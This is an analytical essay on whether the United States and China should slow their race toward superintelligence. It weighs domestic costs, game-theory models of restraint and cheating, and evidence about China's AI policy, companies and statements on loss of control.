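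American voters removed the Republicans from control of Congress in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times gives the high cost of living as one reason, and the result is not good evidence of what voters think about AI. But the election shows how quickly a policy can lose its political support. A race that lasted five years would have to survive at least two national elections, and a programme that depended on secrecy would have trouble building the public support it needed.

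China's leaders don't face elections, and the Chinese public has seemed more favourable to AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Since then, Semafor's *Chinese court says AI displacement is no excuse for firings* (2026) has described a wave of anxiety about jobs. One commentator in state media warned that workers should not become "fish on a chopping block". State media probably would not have published this if the government thought the worry was trivial.

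### The domestic costs of slowing down

Slowing AI would also do harm at home, and some of it would come sooner than the benefits. American spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). In the first ten months of the year, factories added 101,000 jobs and construction companies 95,000, together almost a quarter of all new American jobs, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Not all of those jobs depend on AI, but even a fraction of them would offset many of the layoffs that companies attribute to it.

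A sudden halt to AI development could put builders and electricians out of work and hurt anyone whose savings depend on technology shares. Milder measures would probably do less damage. If companies had to wait a few months before using a new model to help build the next one, they could still sell access to existing models and would still need data centres to run them. But investors might expect lower profits and cancel some projects.

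A country that stopped alone would still face the job losses. If Chinese companies used better AI to make cheaper goods, American workers could lose their jobs to imports without getting any of the income from the technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The objection about bureaucracies deserves attention from anyone worried about concentrated power, because the agency enforcing a halt would need wide authority over private companies.

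Falling behind could unsettle a country in other ways. The Soviet Union's failure to keep up with Western economies helped discredit its government. The Chinese Communist Party justifies its rule partly by promising growth and national strength, so a visible defeat in AI might be more dangerous for it than for an American president, whom voters can replace without changing the system. But countries can lose a technological lead and remain stable. Britain fell behind the United States and Germany in industry before the First World War and stayed a democracy. A gap of a few months between AI models would matter very little to most households, and the political damage would depend mainly on whether they lost jobs or security because of it.

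### Common interests and parallel ones

Washington and Beijing both worry about stability at home, but that alone gives them little reason to work together. Each can insure its own workers without the other's permission. They also want to preserve different things. An American who cares about limits on government power has no interest in helping the Communist Party use AI to control Chinese citizens. Each government might also quietly enjoy its rival's troubles, as long as they didn't threaten the security of the rival's nuclear weapons.

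The United States and China have a common interest where competition makes their domestic problems worse. Chinese officials may hesitate to enforce the rulings on dismissal if they think American companies will gain from replacing workers freely. Friedman told NPR that a government can't set out to dominate AI industries and then act shocked when companies use the technology to replace people. American politicians cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. If both countries slowed down together, each could adopt more protections at home with less worry that the other would take advantage.

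Coordinated pacing would mainly give the two governments time, which would help with some problems more than others. The delay of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes might be long enough for auditors to look for hidden loyalties in a new model, but not to retrain a workforce or, usually, to get a law through Congress. A delay of a year or two would be more useful for both. Even then, companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had, so pacing at the frontier would do more to prevent a seizure of power than to prevent near-term job losses.

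Either government could also waste the time. China might use it to improve surveillance, and the United States might do nothing. Unemployment insurance, retraining and limits on who can command powerful AI would still need domestic laws, which both countries could start on now. They could also learn from each other at little risk. The Chinese measures of October call for more research into AI's effects on employment, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026), and the two governments could compare such findings without revealing anything about their most advanced models.

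## When restraint pays: the game theory

A government that fears war, an uncontrollable AI or a coup at home might still race to superintelligence, because holding back would not stop its rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning is sound. Each state faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Whether restraint can serve a state's interests depends on how it ranks these outcomes.

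### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Aschenbrenner thinks any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each state would be tempted to break out and seize a decisive advantage, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argues that two nuclear powers can deter each other because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. In his view, building AGI and using it as a weapon are the same act, so a country that kept a treaty while its rival secretly broke it would be unable to retaliate.

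In both arguments, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The post that quotes Ash, written by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with the quote, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. Each cell in the table gives the country's payoff and then its rival's.

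| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Country builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival doesn't build, the country gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If the rival builds, it gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Both therefore build and get −1, though both would get 0 if neither built.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different because a race to build it is so dangerous. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races.

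| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. That would make restraint the better choice in every case, which contradicts their text.)

This game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both sides hold back, and in the other, both race. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is the better choice if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

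Katzke and Futerman chose these payoffs to illustrate the structure of the game, and the 11% depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also make holding back alone only one point worse than a mutual race. Ash would put it much lower, since the country would be defenceless. If it were worth −10 and the other payoffs kept their original values, restraint would pay only if the country were more than 58% sure of its rival. Ash's point means that the two sides need much more trust, but the game remains a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

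In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence that would be equally ruinous. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement cut that 20% chance to below 10%, even if cheating remained possible.

A government might also hold back if it thought a Chinese victory less terrible than losing control. If a Chinese victory were half as bad as losing control, and China also had a 10% risk of losing control, holding back would be as bad as an 11% risk of ruin, slightly worse than the 10% risk from going ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. A government that agreed with Compton would compare only the risks of extinction, 2% from holding back and 10% from going ahead,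 and would hold back.

### How dangerous racing has to be

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Katzke and Futerman because it leaves catastrophe out of the payoffs. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a measure of the hostility between them. A country that slows down for safety therefore always loses security if its rival keeps going. The paper justifies leaving out catastrophe by arguing that the danger of being dominated is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. That may be how many officials think, but it doesn't justify ignoring the future danger.

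The philosophy teacher's post adds catastrophe back into the game. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, a catastrophe is worth −*D*, and the payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. The winner has probability *r* of losing control, which causes a catastrophe. A country that builds alone therefore expects (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*. If *r* is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is negative and restraint is better.

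If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50% for restraint to be the better choice, which is roughly what Ash says it would take. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given no figure but say the risk is not zero. The post concludes that an agreement could suit both sides by the companies' own reckoning, though politics might still prevent it.

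The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country that expects its rival to hold back isn't worried about losing. But it does affect how much the country must trust its rival. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The country should hold back if it is more than 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it must be more than 77% sure. Calling a Chinese victory intolerable therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, as well as cutting the margin for safety.

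One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that leaders may want to build superintelligence quickly for personal reasons. If they expect it to cure ageing, they may not want to risk dying before it arrives. The author doubted that government officials think about this, but accepted that company heads might.

### Whether a country would stop alone

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the United States and China would each restrain their own companies without a promise from the other. In his view, the American government would not let a company build AGI that nobody could control, because the government itself would lose power. The Communist Party would stop Chinese companies for the same reason. The two governments would then have a common interest in stopping everyone else. In a passage quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at the think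 tank Convergence Analysis, Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes it.

If Tegmark is right about the risk, a country should certainly hold back when its rival does. The case for holding back is less clear when the rival goes ahead, because one uncontrollable superintelligence could ruin both countries. Holding back would then help only if a second project made catastrophe more likely.

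A country might do better by stopping even if its rival continues. Suppose each project has an independent 15% risk of catastrophe and the first superintelligence can't prevent the second, so two projects together carry a 28% risk. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, a country that stopped alone would expect −2.2 and a country that joined the race would expect −2.5. Under these assumptions, stopping alone is better than racing whenever the risk from each project (*r*) is greater than the value of winning divided by the harm of catastrophe (*W*/*D*), which here is 11%.

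But American and Chinese laboratories use similar methods and would probably fail for similar reasons, so a second project may add little danger. The winner might also prevent the loser from finishing. Either way, a country whose rival is determined to race has much less reason to stop. Tegmark's claim also depends on governments believing that the risk is high. He says that they have not yet understood the payoffs. That would explain why neither has stopped, but it also means that unilateral restraint relies on the hope that they will come to understand them.

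### A model with leaders and followers

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other, and each of the two chooses to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states get −*C*. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, for example, the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice the drop from winning to losing. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced, and then its probability is 15%, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers.

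Two more quantities determine who wins. The capability gap *Δ* measures how far ahead the leader is, and the uncertainty *σ* measures how much luck matters. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where *e* is about 2.718. Two equally capable states would then each have a 50% chance. If only one of them races and *σ* is 0.1, the racing state's chance rises to 82%.

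The table gives the payoffs that follow for a state with an equally capable rival, a winner's advantage of 1 and *σ* of 0.1.

| Outcome for the state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the state does better by racing, whether its rival races or pauses, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, it should match its rival's choice, which makes this a trust dilemma. When *C* is 10, it should pause whatever its rival does.

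Roussel and colleagues derive formulas for the points where the best choice changes. In these formulas, *r* is the risk from racing, here 0.15, and *R* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

- If the rival pauses, pausing pays when *C* > (*W*/*r*) × (1 − exp(−*r*/*σ*)) × *R* − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing pays when *C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (exp(*r*/*σ*) − 1) × *R* − 1.

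These formulas give the following thresholds. Except where the table says otherwise, the two states are equal, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1.

| Case | *C* needed to join a pause | *C* needed to pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Gap of 0.1, leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Gap of 0.1, follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

For equal states, racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below about 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in the world of Trust, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, in the world of Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if the other races, as Tegmark expects. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, so this argument also depends on whether superintelligence would really be decisive.

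In the fourth world, Subversion, a leader pauses and a follower races. With the default values, this can happen only if the gap is more than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, for example, it happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. American critics of a pause fear this outcome. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, concludes, however, that weak or only moderately hostile followers do not use a dangerous technology unless they have caught up with the leader.

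### What the model means by a pause

The model uses "pause" in an unusual sense, because a pause removes all risk and still ends with one state building superintelligence. If both states pause, they are agreeing to run the same race safely. Each keeps its chance of winning, which it would lose under a moratorium, so neither gives up much.

This difference undermines the most striking result, that a state which fears catastrophe enough should pause even if its rival races. In the model, the state should pause because it would still have an 18% chance of winning and would then build superintelligence safely. But if a state that pauses can't win, its rival is certain to win, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unless a second project adds to the danger, joining the race would leave that risk at 15% and give the state a chance of winning. It should then race however large *C* is, and the threshold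 of 8.9 disappears.

The case for mutual restraint holds up better. If a real halt were worth 0.5 to each state, as the model's mutual pause is, a state would keep to it if *C* were above about 2.3, up from 1.6. The trust dilemma therefore remains without the odd definition, but the hope that countries will stop unilaterally depends on it.

The result also depends on how much risk a state takes by racing, and in the model a state gains speed in proportion to that risk. If racing carried a 5% risk, equal states would need a *C* of about 2.9 to join a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that going ahead with extra precautions would sometimes be better than racing or pausing, but leave that option for future work. They also describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, though in their formulas somebody always builds it and *σ* only affects who does.

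Besides polls, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments set up as evidence that states' estimates of *C* are rising. Public concern is poor evidence of how a government estimates *C*. A voter who tells a pollster that AI might cause extinction is mostly expressing a view about the probability, which the model fixes at 15%. Governments also change, and Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues admit that presidents play political games at home that may conflict with the country's long-term interests.

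### Whether a close race is a reason to stop

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its r1 model in January 2025 is a reason for the two countries to cooperate, whereas many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

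Suppose that cancelling is worth 0, winning 1 and losing −3. Running then pays only if the chance of winning is above 75%. If losing is the only danger, two equal rivals should cancel, while a country with a 90% chance of winning should run. But if running also carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe worth −9, even the country with a 90% chance should cancel. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest when rivals are evenly matched, but a leading country that takes loss of control seriously may reach the same conclusion.

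The model of Roussel and colleagues partly supports them. A pause needs both states, so the more reluctant one decides whether it holds. An agreement is easier to keep between equal states, which will both join if *C* is above 1.6. A follower that is 0.1 behind needs a *C* of 2.8, because it will probably lose if it doesn't cheat. But equal states also need an agreement more, because without one they can go on racing until *C* reaches 8.9. At a gap of 0.1, the leader would stop by itself once *C* exceeded 4.3, and the follower would then stop too.

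The two accounts disagree about whether a large lead makes a state more willing to stop. Goldstein and Salib think it is a reason to race, because cancelling the race would throw away a likely victory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead makes a state more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. Goldstein and Salib would be right under a real moratorium, because the United States, as the leader, would give up more than China by stopping completely. It might reasonably ask for something in return.

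Goldstein and Salib also consider an objection based on momentum. The margin of victory doesn't matter in a footrace, but a bigger lead in AI might be worth disproportionately more, especially if AI speeds up its own development. They accept that a country already well ahead would then have good reason to press on. But they argue that when the race is nearly tied, each extra effort brings little advantage, and the rival can match it.

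This answer works if a small lead stays small. If AI that does AI research can turn a one-month lead into a one-year lead, the first month is worth far more than it seems at the time. Two equal rivals would then have good reason to cancel the race but also a strong temptation to cheat.

### What rivals know about each other

Whether states take dangerous shortcuts also depends on what they know. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams trade safety for speed and the team with the best performance always wins. The newer model adds luck, and uses the term decisiveness for how reliably better performance brings victory. If one state's performance is 0.1 better than the other's, it has a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2, 73% at 10, and 99% at 50.

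Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting if a small gain will settle the race. This qualifies the finding that teams are in more danger when they know one another's capabilities. Such knowledge leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut corners if they are close. In one set of simulations with bitter rivals, this knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above that.

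Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

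When rivals were close, openness had the opposite effect. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made President Dwight Eisenhower speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and no rival began a race in response. These cases fit the model, but its designers picked them as illustrations, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have started a nuclear race.

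Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast quite accurately when they would have a bomb, and they put much more effort into speed. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities will become more dangerous as superintelligence gets closer, so governments that want to use openness to build trust would do better to start early.

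Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gains less from being careful, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway, so both take less care. They expect a democracy to take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to skimp on safety. They do not model agreements, but acknowledge that information could play a different role there by letting each state make its restraint conditional on the other's.

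### Slowing down over several rounds

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), studies something closer to pacing than to a moratorium. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them always gets there. The first gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

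Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than the cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of a trust dilemma. In the table, *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before the cost.

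| Outcome for the country | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

Restraint can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries can change their pace in response to each other. Suppose *c* is 1 and each country promises to keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before the rival can respond, a country that breaks its promise has a 10% chance of getting 7 and a 90% chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 5. That averages 5.2, less than the 6 from keeping the promise. Breaking the promise is better only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond is above 50%.

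The promise therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer or if going faster brings in more money in the meantime, and easier to keep if each side can detect cheating quickly. If both countries knew which round would be the last, the agreement would unravel. Neither could punish cheating in that round, so both would cheat in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

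*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats the speed of detection as central. If a country that cheats is caught quickly, its chance of winning the race that follows is close to 50%. Suppose that race has a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. The country then gains by cheating only if winning is worth more than 2.4 times as much as the agreement. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 90%, that threshold falls to 1.3 times.

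Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of new "wonder weapons" all make the competition worse. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds risks that build up over time. *Against racing to AGI* gives a more hopeful account of combining threats with cooperation, in which deterrence could buy time and cooperation could help researchers make more progress on safety in that time.

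Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same rewards and dangers, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. Suppose Washington puts the shared cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Washington would keep to the baseline if Beijing did. Beijing would expect 7 from accelerating alone and only 6 from mutual restraint, so it would accelerate. If Washington expected this, it would accelerate too, and both countries would end up worse off than if both had kept to the baseline.

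## What China wants from AI and whether it is racing

The payoffs in these models are guesses about what each government wants. Supporters of a race are confident that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. That claim is easily confused with two weaker ones, that China is already racing and that it would start if it thought the United States was about to win. Even if one of these is true, China might still stop if the United States stopped. China might also eventually reach superintelligence without racing, by steadily improving its commercial models while American laboratories made no progress.

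The evidence about China's aims comes from its leaders' speeches, the state's plans and budgets, what companies say and build, and how regulators and researchers treat safety. Speeches are the weakest evidence because they are easy to make and often meant for foreigners. Spending, chips and delays are stronger evidence because they are hard to fake.

### Where the idea of a race came from

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu tells the story in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how technology companies used the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional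 hearings, and which policies they wanted.

The race with China has been used to justify different policies over time. In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over the misuse of its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The race was used to justify controls on chip exports under President Biden, and has mostly been used to justify lighter regulation under Trump.

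Politicians in both US parties now describe AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

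Many people gained from the idea of a race, but that doesn't make the idea false. Some of its supporters had no contracts to win, and export controls cost Nvidia, a leading American company, billions of dollars in sales. Liu accepts that some believers have legitimate concerns. The research explains why Americans came to believe in a race better than it shows whether China is in one.

It also shows how poor some of the evidence was. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Stanford's AI Index puts American private investment at about 23 times China's, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two figures probably measure different things, since Stanford's leaves out government money, but a legislator who heard only one would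 have been badly misled.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. When DeepSeek released its r1 model, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares plunged. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. The paper warns that a government AGI project that wrongly thought it was in a close race could take catastrophic risks for no reason.

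### The AI Plus policy

China's main national policy for AI is to spread it through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan sets no target for AGI or superintelligence.

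Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke explain the thinking behind this policy in their 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. China's leaders want AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports, so the government has tried to give large and small firms more computing power and data. Most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are not sure that China's top leaders want AGI, and found no sign of a large state investment in a project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

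AI appears to be spreading quickly in China, according to official figures. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025, and daily use of AI, measured in the units of text that models process, rose more than a thousandfold in two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). At that rate, use doubled roughly every ten weeks. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports an AI adoption rate of more than 80% in major industries, which could be a share of firms or of activities, depending on how officials define it. That figure may not mean much, since a factory that uses one chatbot could count as having adopted AI.

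The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI is weaker evidence than it seems that China isn't racing, because the United States doesn't have one either. American AI companies compete with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same with help from the state. Bank of China announced in 2025 that it would provide a trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years. AI Plus also pays for data centres, chips and engineers that China could later use for something more ambitious.

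In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), Rapley describes the United States as running a sprint and China a marathon. If he is right, China is competing hard but has no particular reason to cut safety tests to reach superintelligence a few months sooner.

AI has become more important to China's leaders since 2025. In July 2026, Xi Jinping himself opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted this as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy as well as a technology priority. That strategy includes influencing the rules for AI. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

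### What Chinese companies say and build

Several Chinese companies openly say they want to build AGI or something beyond it. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan Alibaba had already committed over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has also named AGI as his company's goal.

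Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a grand vision helps it justify its spending and attract customers. But the same is true of American companies. If Sam Altman's essays count as evidence of an American race, Wu's roadmap should count as evidence of a Chinese one. Even Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. By then, the claim that only Americans are interested in it was too strong.

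Chinese companies have far less computing power with which to pursue these ambitions, and Beijing's response to this shortage is some of the best evidence about its priorities. According to an article from Fudan University, in May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Nvidia had not delivered any when the article appeared later that month. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so buying the full amount, as many as 750,000 chips, would have added about a sixth to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress later estimated China could use. Those chips would also have had more than nine times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger.

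A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips, even if that hurt its own chipmakers. The Fudan article attributes the refusal more to American conditions. These included a cut of the proceeds for the American government and testing in the United States, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Either way, Beijing was willing to give up computing power now to depend less on a rival later.

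This is evidence against an all-out sprint, but China could still be in a long race. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several kinds of Chinese chip. If Huawei and others overcome their shortage of memory, China could race in the 2030s without needing another country's approval. Supporters of export controls might see this as a reason to move quickly while the controls still work.

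American officials cite the copying of models as evidence of China's intentions. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly based in China, to extract abilities from American models. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called such efforts "aggressive" and "malicious", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

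Copying on this scale would show that Chinese companies badly want to keep up, but a company that relied on it could not get far ahead. It is a sensible way to sell cheap models a few months after American companies release expensive ones. It could also be the early part of a plan to stay close and overtake them later, and the copying looks the same in both cases.

In 2025 the technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that China's leading AI developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That June, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. Both could be partly right, since an army can use a model built by a civilian company, as the American armed forces do. Military use of AI would not by itself show that China was racing to superintelligence.

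### What Beijing says about the risks

China's leaders talk about losing control of AI more openly than Trump does. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Dalian about "risks of losing control of technology" and said the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*. CBS News reports that Xi also warned of a "loss of control" that month.

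In July Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain under human control. He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He called for laws, monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency plans, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider. In the same part of the speech, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not name the United States, but Washington defends its chip controls on national security grounds.

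Chinese officials often have other dangers in mind. On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political system, and warned that certain countries and organisations could now find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of rogue AI, foreign hackers or dissidents.

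China's updated AI safety framework, a technical document published the next day, was closer to the concerns of American researchers. It described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and asked for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceeded human control. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out that Amodei had just cited the same process as a reason for greater caution. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, according to Enikos' *Κίνα: Γιατί αρνείται να πατήσει «φρένο» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

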